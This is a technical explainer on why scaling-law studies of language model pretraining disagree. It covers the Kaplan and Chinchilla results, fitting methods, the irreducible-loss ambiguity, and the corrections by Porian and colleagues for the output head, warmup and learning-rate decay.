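# Why Scaling Studies of Language Model Pretraining Disagree: Implementation Details, Choice of Axes and the Survey Evidence

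## What do scaling studies of language models measure?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Training the largest models costs so much that developers usually get one attempt, so they must decide beforehand how big the network should be and how much text to train it on. Scaling studies inform that choice. Researchers train a series of smaller models, record how well each one predicts text, and fit an equation, called a scaling law, to the results. They use it to estimate how well a much larger model would predict text, or how to divide a much larger budget between model size and amount of text.

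*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) set the pattern for most later work. Researchers call the second the Chinchilla study, after the model it introduced. The two papers gave incompatible advice about how large a model to train.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

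N is the number of parameters in a network, which are the adjustable numbers in its matrices. In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, N is roughly 12 × (number of layers) × (width)², where width is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the network. With 48 layers and a width of 1,600, N is about 1.5 billion. The formula leaves out the embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues also left it out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted it. Counting the embedding adds about 5 percent to N for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a network of 2 layers and width 128, which Kaplan and colleagues also trained, the embedding has about sixteen times as many parameters as the formula counts.

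Software splits a text into tokens, usually words or fragments of words, before the network processes it. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a token averaged 4.3 characters and a word averaged 1.4 tokens. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each position the model assigns some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p, in units called nats per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. At a loss of 2, the typical probability on the correct token (the geometric mean) is 13.5 percent. Researchers normally compute the loss on text held out from training. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used a smoothed training loss, reasoning that the two are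 equivalent as long as the model does not see its data repeatedly.

The last quantity, C, is compute: the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions and multiplications, in the whole training run. Studies commonly estimate it as

C ≈ 6ND

and the six comes from following one parameter and one token through training. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the parameter multiplies one number and the product goes into a running sum. That is two operations. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change to lower the loss, and for every matrix this takes two more multiplications of the same size as the forward one. One of them yields the gradient (the direction and amount of change) for the matrix's own parameters. The other yields the gradient for the matrix's inputs, which the calculation needs in order to continue into the layer before.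 So the backward pass adds four operations, and the total is six per parameter per token. The full derivation is in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook by researchers at Google DeepMind. The research group Epoch AI likewise puts the backward pass at twice the cost of the forward pass in typical layers.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. The formula is a good approximation within limits, but it omits the part of attention (the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones) whose compute depends on the length of the text. According to the textbook chapter, this part is T/(8 × width) of the rest for a text of T tokens, so at a width of about 8,000 it equals the rest only at around 64,000 tokens. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations one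 type at a time, they got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so for them N must be the number of parameters that a token activates, which can be far smaller than the model's total.

### Two studies and their advice

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and compute over several orders of magnitude, as long as the other factors were not limiting. The exponent for compute was 0.050, with no irreducible loss subtracted, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent.

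"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, so ten times the compute called for a model about five times larger and not quite twice the text. The paper recommended training "very large models" and stopping well before convergence, when the loss was still about 10 percent above its converged value. By its estimate, this would reach the same loss as the usual practice of training to within 2 percent of convergence, with 2.7 times the parameters and 65 percent less compute.

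The exponent of 0.73 includes a correction for batch size (the amount of text processed between parameter updates). Most of the runs used one batch size, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much compute each result would have needed with much smaller batches. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the uncorrected fit has an exponent of 0.88. Porian and colleagues also credit the Kaplan law with influencing the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

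Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so a model twice as large should be trained on twice as many tokens. Their projections come to about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, such as 20 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one of 10 billion. By that standard, the large models of the day were several times too big for their compute budgets.

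Hoffmann and colleagues tested the claim in two ways. In the more famous test, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the text. It did better on nearly every evaluation, scoring 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. But Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), so some of its lead may not come from the allocation of compute. The second, smaller test isolates the allocation better. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the Kaplan law implied a model of 4.7 billion parameters and the new analysis implied one of 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models of about these sizes with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions,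 and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on far more text per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run. The rule still matters for the largest models in a family, which are often trained close to it, according to Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*.

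### Three ways to find the best size

The optimal model size N* is the one that gives the lowest loss at compute C. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed N* ∝ C^a and estimated the allocation exponent a by three procedures. On a plot of N* against C with logarithmic axes, this power law is a straight line with slope a.

Approach 1 uses whole training curves. The researchers trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters four times each, with the learning rate (the size of each update) falling tenfold over a different amount of data each time. Each run yields a curve of loss against compute spent so far. The lowest loss that any run reaches at each amount of compute forms the lower envelope of these curves. At 1,500 points along the envelope, the researchers recorded the size of the model with the lowest loss and the number of tokens it had processed. A line fitted to those sizes had a slope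 of 0.50.

Approach 2 fixes compute first. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and at each one trained models of many sizes, giving every model just enough tokens to use up the budget. At each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, called the IsoFLOP curve. Models on the left are too small to benefit from all the text they process, and models on the right are so large that the budget runs out early in their training. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola in log N to each curve, took its lowest point as N*, and fitted a line with slope 0.49 through the nine lowest points. The true curve is only roughly a parabola, but the method requires just quadratic and linear fits, and Czech and colleagues find it in use at Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon, among others.

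Approach 3 fits one equation to the final losses of all the runs together:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by having only D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues searched for the five constants that minimized the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, using a measure of error that gives little weight to outliers. They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, these constants give 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 nats per token. The resulting allocation exponent was 0.46.

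Hoffmann and colleagues presented their exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 as agreeing, but the differences matter at large scale. For a model of a trillion parameters, Approach 1 implies 21 trillion tokens and Approach 3 implies 94 trillion. The discrepancy arose because the original fitting search stopped before it reached the best fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the data points from a published figure, left out five outliers and fitted the equation again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, with an allocation exponent of 0.51. A later recovery of the data, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), also gave an exponent of about 0.50. These results support the original advice to increase model size and training data in equal proportion, but not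 the published constants, which most people still quote.

### Two exponents from one equation

Unlike the other two approaches, Approach 3 lets us derive both of the rates that scaling studies report. These rates are easy to confuse, and the derivation is short enough to give in full.

Fix the compute C. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D = C/(6N), and the loss above E depends on N alone:

L − E = A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

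The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second swells, because a larger model gets fewer tokens. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition through by N leaves

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

so at the best size the two penalties balance, each weighted by its own exponent. This gives a quick check on any model. For Chinchilla the published constants make the left side 0.028 and the right side 0.046, which would mean that it should have been smaller and seen more text. With the refitted constants both sides are about 0.028.

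Replacing D by C/(6N) and solving for N gives the first rate:

N* ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

D* then takes the rest of the compute and grows as C^(α/(α+β)). For the second rate, put N* back into A/N^α. Raising C^(β/(α+β)) to the power −α gives C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the data term, treated the same way with D*, gives exactly the same power. Hence

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The first is the allocation exponent, a = β/(α+β). The second is the loss exponent, αβ/(α+β), here after subtracting the irreducible loss.

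With the published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the allocation exponent is 0.28/0.62 = 0.45 (the study's 0.46 comes from less rounded values) and the loss exponent is 0.095/0.62 = 0.154. With a thousand times more compute, the optimal model is then 23 times larger and is trained on 44 times as many tokens, and the reducible part of the loss falls to 35 percent of its original value. With the refitted constants, the allocation exponent is 0.51 and the loss exponent is 0.178, and the reducible part falls to 29 percent.

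The allocation exponent describes how to divide compute between model size and training data, and the loss exponent describes how fast loss falls as compute grows. Either can change while the other stays the same. If α and β are both 0.2, the allocation exponent is 0.5 and the loss exponent is 0.1. If both are 0.4, the allocation exponent is still 0.5, but the loss exponent doubles to 0.2. Swapping the published values, so that α is 0.28 and β is 0.34, raises the allocation exponent from 0.45 to 0.55 and leaves the loss exponent unchanged. A higher allocation exponent therefore doesn't imply a faster fall in loss. The Chinchilla loss exponent of 0.154 is about three times Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050, but this doesn't mean the Chinchilla models improved three times as fast, because only the Chinchilla figure is calculated with E subtracted from the loss.

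### What a thousandfold increase does to the disagreement

Differences in the allocation exponent look small because the studies that estimate it cover a limited range of compute, but the exponent is meant for extrapolating beyond that range. Suppose a model of 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, is the best use of its compute budget, and the budget then grows a thousandfold.

| Allocation exponent | Where it comes from | Model grows by | Tokens grow by | Resulting model | Tokens per parameter |
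|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Hoffmann and colleagues, Approach 1 | 32 times | 32 times | 32 billion parameters, 632 billion tokens | 20 |
| 0.73 | Kaplan and colleagues, corrected for batch size | 155 times | 6.5 times | 155 billion parameters, 129 billion tokens | 0.8 |
| 0.88 | Kaplan and colleagues, uncorrected | 437 times | 2.3 times | 437 billion parameters, 46 billion tokens | 0.1 |

All three runs use the same amount of training compute. According to the refitted equation of Besiroglu and colleagues, a well-proportioned run would need only about 43 percent of that compute to match the final loss of the model with 155 billion parameters, so training that model would waste more than half the budget. Matching the model with 437 billion parameters would take about 12 percent. The true figure for the larger model is probably lower, because the few runs in the Chinchilla data with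 less than 0.4 tokens per parameter did markedly worse than the equation predicts.

Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. This tolerance helps when training a model, but it makes the exponent harder to measure, because the best size at each budget is hard to locate and small errors in it can change the slope of the fitted line. The line may also not be straight. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best size grow more slowly at their highest budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating how large the largest models should be.

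### Where a study has to choose

Researchers make many decisions before they can estimate any of these exponents. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the work into designing the recipe, training, evaluating and fitting, and the checklist proposed in *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) covers much the same steps. For the axes, researchers decide whether N and C include the embedding and the output head (the matrix that turns vectors back into token predictions), whether to compute C from 6ND or a fuller count, whether to measure data in tokens or characters, and on what text to compute the loss. For training, they choose a tokenizer, a dataset, a ratio of depth to width, a batch size and a learning rate with its schedule, and decide which of these to retune as the models grow. They also decide how many runs to do, what range of sizes and tokens per parameter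 to cover, whether to count losses from the middle of training as data points, and which outliers to drop. For the fit, they choose an equation, with or without E, a measure of misfit, and a search procedure and its starting point. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues made different choices about the axes, the training, the runs and the fit.

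## Why do reported rates of loss improvement differ threefold?

Most of the gap between the Kaplan loss exponent of 0.050 and the Chinchilla one of 0.154 comes from the equations behind them. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law,

L = k·C^(−f)

which is a straight line on logarithmic axes and heads towards zero as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues' equation implies a saturating power law for the best loss at each budget,

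L = E + k·C^(−f)

where only the part of the loss above E shrinks as a power of compute. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their line could not continue forever. They saw no departure from it at the largest scales they trained, but noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

### From one exponent to the other

The slope of a curve on logarithmic axes is the percentage change in L for each one percent change in C. To find it for the saturating law, differentiate L with respect to C, which gives −f·k·C^(−f−1), and multiply by C/L. The result is −f·k·C^(−f)/L. Since k·C^(−f) is the same thing as L − E, the size of the slope is

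s = f·(L − E)/L

If f = 0.15, E = 1.7 and the loss is 2.5, the reducible part is 0.8, or 32 percent of the total, and the slope is 0.15 × 0.32 = 0.048. From the same runs near that loss, one researcher could therefore correctly report 0.048 for the total loss and another 0.15 for the reducible part. With ten times the compute, the reducible part falls by 29 percent, from 0.80 to 0.57, and the total loss falls by 9 percent, from 2.50 to 2.27.

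The slope also changes along the curve, because the reducible part is a shrinking share of the total:

| Loss | Part above E | Slope on logarithmic axes | Compute, relative to the run at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.077 | 1/220 |
| 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.065 | 1/25 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.023 | 690 |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 1 million |

A straight line fitted to such runs has roughly their average slope, so adding larger runs would lower the reported exponent even if the training stayed the same. Czech and colleagues point out that when the loss is very close to E, all ways of dividing the compute give about the same loss, and scaling laws no longer help to choose between them.

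The Chinchilla runs illustrate the conversion. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues (E = 1.82 and a loss exponent of 0.178), the best loss is 3.03 at the smallest of the nine IsoFLOP budgets and 2.22 at the largest. On log-log axes, a straight line between those two points has a slope of 0.050, the same as Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. The local slope falls from 0.071 at the smallest budget to 0.032 at the largest. The exact match with Kaplan and colleagues is partly luck, since the two groups used different text and tokenizers.

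### What published studies report

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers and, as background, collects loss exponents from ten earlier studies. Kaplan and colleagues report an exponent for compute directly, as do Brown and colleagues (2020) in the GPT-3 paper and Dey and colleagues (2025) in a comparison of two initialization schemes. Charles and colleagues (2025), who studied distributed training, reported an exponent for model size, which had to be converted to one for compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters takes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N² of training compute, so a loss that falls as N^(−0.095) falls as C^(−0.048).

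For other papers, Ferbach and colleagues fitted the curves themselves. They read data points off figures in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), DeepSeek's 2024 scaling study, the paper by Porian and colleagues, and the Gemstones study by McLeish and colleagues (2025), which Ferbach's table wrongly credits to Gadre. For Qiu and colleagues (2025), another optimizer study, they used a table of results.

| Study | Exponent without E | Exponent with E | How obtained |
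|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | | Stated in the paper |
| Brown and colleagues (GPT-3) | 0.048 | | Stated in the paper |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (Chinchilla) | 0.05 | 0.154 | Pure fit to their data; calculated from α and β |
| OpenAI (GPT-4) | 0.067 | 0.120 | Read off a figure |
| DeepSeek | 0.048 | | Read off a figure |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.050 | | Read off a figure |
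| Charles and colleagues | 0.048 | | Converted from model size |
| Dey and colleagues | 0.051–0.056 | | Stated in the paper |
| McLeish and colleagues (Gemstones) | | 0.052 | Read off a figure |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.049–0.051 | | Taken from a table |
| Ferbach and colleagues | 0.043–0.048 | 0.065–0.074 | Own runs, three ways of counting compute |

Apart from GPT-4, every pure power law in the table has an exponent between 0.043 and 0.056. The exponents from fits with an irreducible loss E vary much more. The Gemstones exponent is close to those of the pure fits, although Ferbach and colleagues list it as including an irreducible loss. They don't give the value of that loss, so the entry may be in the wrong category. Without it, the exponents with E still range from 0.065 to 0.154. Subtracting E explains why the Chinchilla exponent is so much higher than Kaplan and colleagues', but it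 does not bring all studies to a common value of 0.15.

The GPT-4 entry is the most informative, because both values come from the same points, which span about ten orders of magnitude in compute. The pure power law had an R² (the share of variation in loss that a curve accounts for) of 0.96. Adding an irreducible loss raised the R² to 0.9999 and nearly doubled the exponent. OpenAI also included an irreducible loss in its own equation, which it fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That equation accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal collection of code.

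### The case for including E

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, argue that leaving out the constant E makes exponents much too low and fits much worse. Their main example is Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They fitted loss against model size for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without the constant. Leaving it out cut the exponent almost in half and made the mean squared error of the fit nearly ten times larger. They conclude that loss should follow a curve on logarithmic axes, and that the common practice of fitting a straight line is a mistake.

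This example concerns model size, not compute, so the constant includes more than the unpredictability of text. It is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have after 300 billion tokens, and more data could remove part of it. A third adjustable number will also improve any fit to six points, though seldom by a factor of ten. For compute, Barkeshli and colleagues used the recovered Chinchilla data and estimated an exponent of 0.16 after subtracting E. They interpolated between the runs with a small neural network instead of Hoffmann and colleagues' equation for N and D, so an exponent near 0.15 does not depend on that equation.

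Including a constant also improves the fit to Ferbach and colleagues' own runs, though by less. With the embedding and output head counted in compute, forcing E to zero lowered R² from 0.9971 to 0.9928, and the line missed the smallest runs in a consistent direction. With those matrices left out, as Kaplan and colleagues did, R² fell only from 0.9998 to 0.9988. The curve is nearly straight on that axis, which may partly explain why Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend.

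Pure power laws remain in use. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits straight lines to the logarithms of loss and compute to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models. This is a reasonable summary of runs over the range they cover. Beyond that range, a straight line will predict losses that are too low if loss has a floor.

Including E made little difference in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which pools published results from many different models. It found that loss falls roughly as C^(−1/20), and adding an irreducible loss as a check left the exponents very similar. Differences between the models' training recipes could easily hide the slight bend that an irreducible loss produces. Poorly tuned runs can also cause problems. Porian and colleagues found that a saturating fit predicted larger runs only when they had tuned the training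 settings at each size.

### Why E is hard to measure

Nobody has observed E, because every run stops far short of unlimited compute. The slope formula, solved for f, shows the difficulty:

f = s·L/(L − E)

Runs over a narrow range determine the loss L and the slope s fairly well, but for any E below L there is an f that gives the same loss and slope. At L = 2.5 and s = 0.048, for example, f is 0.048 if E is 0, 0.08 if E is 1.0, and 0.15 if E is 1.7. These three curves are almost impossible to tell apart over a tenfold range of compute:

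| Compute, relative to the middle of the range | Loss if E = 0, f = 0.048 | Loss if E = 1.0, f = 0.08 | Loss if E = 1.7, f = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 2.642 | 2.645 | 2.651 |
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 3.2 | 2.366 | 2.368 | 2.373 |
| 1,000 | 1.795 | 1.863 | 1.984 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.288 | 1.497 | 1.801 |

The curves in the first three rows differ by at most 0.009 nats, about a third of a percent of the loss. Yet they imply that reaching a loss of 1.8 would take about 940 times the compute on the first curve, 2,600 times on the second and a million times on the third, which never reaches 1.7.

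Only the bend in the curve can separate the candidates, and researchers need either a very wide range of compute or runs close to the floor to see it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls E the hardest constant to identify, because the model, the dataset and the training run must all be large at once, which is the most expensive combination to test. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models trained on text and images, had six points per system over about one order of magnitude in compute. E traded off strongly against the slope, so the researchers fitted a single E for both systems, then repeated the fits with other values of E to see how much the exponents changed.

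A wider range doesn't always solve the problem. Ferbach and colleagues' runs covered about four orders of magnitude, but their exponent f still depended on the cap they set on E. With E capped at 0.11, the fit gave E = 0.013 and f = 0.048. With their default cap, 95 percent of the lowest loss they had observed, it gave E = 1.05 and f = 0.074. A cap of 2.0 should not have changed a fit with E = 1.05, but it gave E = 0.89 and f = 0.068. The search had apparently stopped at different pairs of E and f among the many that fit about equally well.

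The choice of equation also matters, because the same runs are compatible with very different floors. When Ferbach and colleagues added a second power-law term, to allow for a steep early phase and a slower later one, the estimated floor, E, fell from 1.04 to 0.11. The two exponents were about 0.21 and 0.03. R² rose from 0.9971 to 0.99996, but a closer fit was to be expected because the longer equation has two more constants for each optimizer.

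Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much this ambiguity can affect a forecast. They generated ten artificial data points between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs, with 2 percent noise, from a curve they designed to be ambiguous. Two saturating power laws fitted the points almost equally well, with fitting errors less than 0.12 percent apart. But at 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two curves differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

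They then fitted the full equation, with separate terms for N and D, to real data from four studies, including Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. For each dataset they looked for alternative fits at least as good as the one from the standard procedure. The most optimistic and most pessimistic alternatives differed by factors of 14 to 146 in compute. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best possible fit. But on the artificial data both curves were practically optimal, so a better search alone would not remove the ambiguity. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that the forecast error due to uncertainty in the exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of how far the forecast extends beyond the runs. Estimating the floor as well makes the forecast even less certain.

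If E measured the unpredictability of text, it would not depend on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a fitted floor of 1.857 nats for ordinary language models, close to the Chinchilla values. Adding a module meant to make the models easier to interpret lowered the floor to 1.193, with loss measured in the same way. The two floors cannot both be the unavoidable loss of the text, so at least one must reflect something else, such as a limitation of the model or a bend in the curve that the fit has absorbed into E.

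The best loss that any model has achieved does put an upper limit on E. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte (loss per byte of text instead of per token). The best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, so the study repeats its analysis with that value as the floor. The two floors are only 7 percent apart, but the difference matters more the closer a model's loss is to the floor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682, of which 0.089 is reducible under the first assumption and 0.044 under the second. The formula for f has L − E in the denominator, so halving the reducible part doubles the exponent calculated from a given slope.

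The uncertainty in E can even reverse a comparison between two designs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely. The paper then compared two versions of the transformer, one with normalization layers (steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range) before each main operation and one with them after. When each version had its own E, the extrapolated curve for the "after" version overtook the other at sizes beyond those tested, but when both shared one E, the "before" version stayed ahead.

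The two sets of fits predicted the losses of held-out models with 134 million parameters about equally well, so this test gave no clear reason to prefer either set. Lourie and colleagues preferred the "before" version because it was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes they had trained.

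## Why did the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies recommend different model sizes?

Subtracting the irreducible loss explains most of the gap between the two loss exponents, but it can't explain the gap between the allocation exponents. Taking the same constant off every loss leaves the lowest point of an IsoFLOP curve exactly where it was. The allocation gap is also the more expensive one. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the best model size as

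N* = 1.3 billion × (C / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.73

For Chinchilla's compute budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, the Kaplan study's formula gives a model with about 820 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. That is about twelve times Chinchilla's parameter count and a twelfth of its training tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues offered two reasons for the difference. The first was the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on the same schedule, in which the learning rate fell to zero along a cosine curve over 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. They estimated the loss of a shorter run by taking the loss partway through a long one, when the learning rate was still high. A model usually reaches a lower loss once its learning rate has come down, so these estimates were higher than the loss a short run could reach with its own schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues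 argued that this led the Kaplan study to underestimate how well models train on less data, and contributed to its conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

The Chinchilla team's second reason was model size. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' had fewer than 100 million. The Chinchilla team also saw a slight curve in the relation between compute and loss.

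The learning rate schedule became the usual explanation for the disagreement, but Hoffmann and colleagues had shown only that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the allocation exponent. If the lack of decay raises the loss of every run on an IsoFLOP curve by about the same amount, the curve moves up and its lowest point stays at the same model size.

### One correction at a time

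Porian and colleagues tested the explanation by rebuilding the Kaplan setup and changing it step by step until it gave the Chinchilla result. They analyzed over 900 training runs with models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times larger than the last. (Li and colleagues put the number of runs at 16, but that is the number of sizes.) They used a modern architecture based on Meta's Llama models, so the setup did not exactly match the 2020 experiments, but the range of sizes and compute was similar.

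They ran every experiment on two datasets. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, and is much like the text Kaplan and colleagues used. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens from a general web crawl and resembles the largest part of Hoffmann and colleagues' mixture.

The analysis was a variant of Approach 2. The researchers set twelve compute budgets, each double the one before, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and drew a smooth curve of loss against model size at each. To estimate the uncertainty in each curve's minimum, they repeatedly added random noise to the losses, about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and located the minimum each time. They used the median as N* for that budget. They then fitted a line through the twelve estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

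| Setup | Allocation exponent, RefinedWeb | Allocation exponent, OpenWebText2 | Range of best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan setup, reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output head counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned batch size, learning rate and β₂, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

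Each row keeps the changes above it, except that the last one returns to a constant learning rate, so the tuning starts from 0.602, not 0.571. The target for the first row is 0.88, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent before their batch-size correction.

The last column shows that the Kaplan setup went wrong mainly at small compute budgets. An allocation exponent above 0.5 means that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, so the high end of each range belongs to the smallest budgets. From the first row to the last, the high end drops from 1,536 to 16, while the low end only rises from 8 to 14. Part of the drop at the high end is due to the definition of N, which leaves out the output head in the first row. The Kaplan setup made very small models trained on a great deal of text look best at small budgets. Its estimates of the best model size were therefore too low at small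 budgets and about right at large ones, which made the fitted line too steep.

The two datasets give nearly the same exponents at every step, so the difference in training text between the original studies can't explain much of their disagreement. DeepSeek's 2024 scaling study had suggested that training text might matter more, because its exponent rose to 0.578 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset, and they suspect that DeepSeek's runs trained on the text more than once.

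### The output head

Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of N because this gave cleaner trends. When they counted them, loss appeared to depend on the number of layers as well as on model size. Without them, models of different depths fell on a single curve. The models were trained almost to convergence, so the argument concerned which parameters matter for the loss, not how much compute training takes.

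Kaplan and colleagues then used the same N to estimate compute. Leaving out the embedding hardly affects the estimate, because looking up a token's vector takes no matrix multiplication. But at every position the output head multiplies a vector by a matrix with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, and each of its parameters uses as much compute as a parameter anywhere else. Kaplan and colleagues listed this operation in their table of compute estimates but left it out of the total. Porian and colleagues think the reason may be that the head and the embedding shared one matrix in those models.

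Porian and colleagues' smallest model has a width of 96 and a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens. Its head has 4.8 million parameters and the other counted matrices have a total of 0.33 million, so leaving out the head omits 94 percent of the compute. In the largest model, the head has 76 million of 902 million parameters, so leaving it out omits 8 percent.

When the head's compute is left out of the budget, the smallest model receives nearly sixteen times its nominal compute, while the largest receives only about 9 percent extra. This makes small models look better than they are, especially at low budgets, where the best model is likely to be small. Counting the head's compute lowered the exponent from 0.835 to 0.706.

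Leaving out part of the compute distorts the exponent only if that part's share of the total changes with model size. Porian and colleagues' own estimate leaves out attention compute, which would add between 10 and 21 percent at every size. Including it hardly changed their results.

### The warmup

Researchers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, because large updates can destabilize a freshly initialized network. Kaplan and colleagues did this over 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens at 524,288 tokens per batch. This warmup is a reasonable length for a full run of 250,000 steps, where it takes up a little over 1 percent of training.

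The best run for a small budget, however, is far shorter. A model of 5.2 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter would finish after about 200 steps, when the learning rate had reached only 7 percent of its peak. At low budgets, a run can get past the warmup only if the model is even smaller and trains on more text, so the estimate of the best model size comes out too low and that of the best amount of text too high. Once budgets are large enough to clear the warmup, the best amount of text grows only slowly, and nearly all additional compute seems best used for a larger model. In Kaplan and colleagues' plot, the best number of steps at many budgets is below or close to 3,000, the length of the warmup.

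Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts as many tokens as the model has parameters. For the smallest model, this is about ten steps at the same batch size. The exponent fell from 0.706 to 0.602. To check the rule, they trained a model of 108 million parameters on 2.1 billion tokens with warmups of different lengths. Warmups of one to four tokens per parameter gave losses within 0.008 of each other. A warmup of sixteen tokens per parameter, about four fifths of the run, gave a loss 0.054 higher than a warmup of one token per parameter.

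### Learning-rate decay

Porian and colleagues next tested the explanation that Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, which concerned the learning rate schedule. In the rebuilt Kaplan setup, no compute budget called for more than 10 billion tokens, but the cosine schedule was set for 131 billion. The learning rate falls by less than 1.5 percent over the first 10 billion tokens of such a schedule, so it was in effect constant in these runs. Porian and colleagues therefore trained new models of seven sizes for each budget, with the learning rate falling to 1 percent of its peak by the end of each run. This roughly doubled the compute the experiment needed, because a run with its own decay yields a data point for only one budget.

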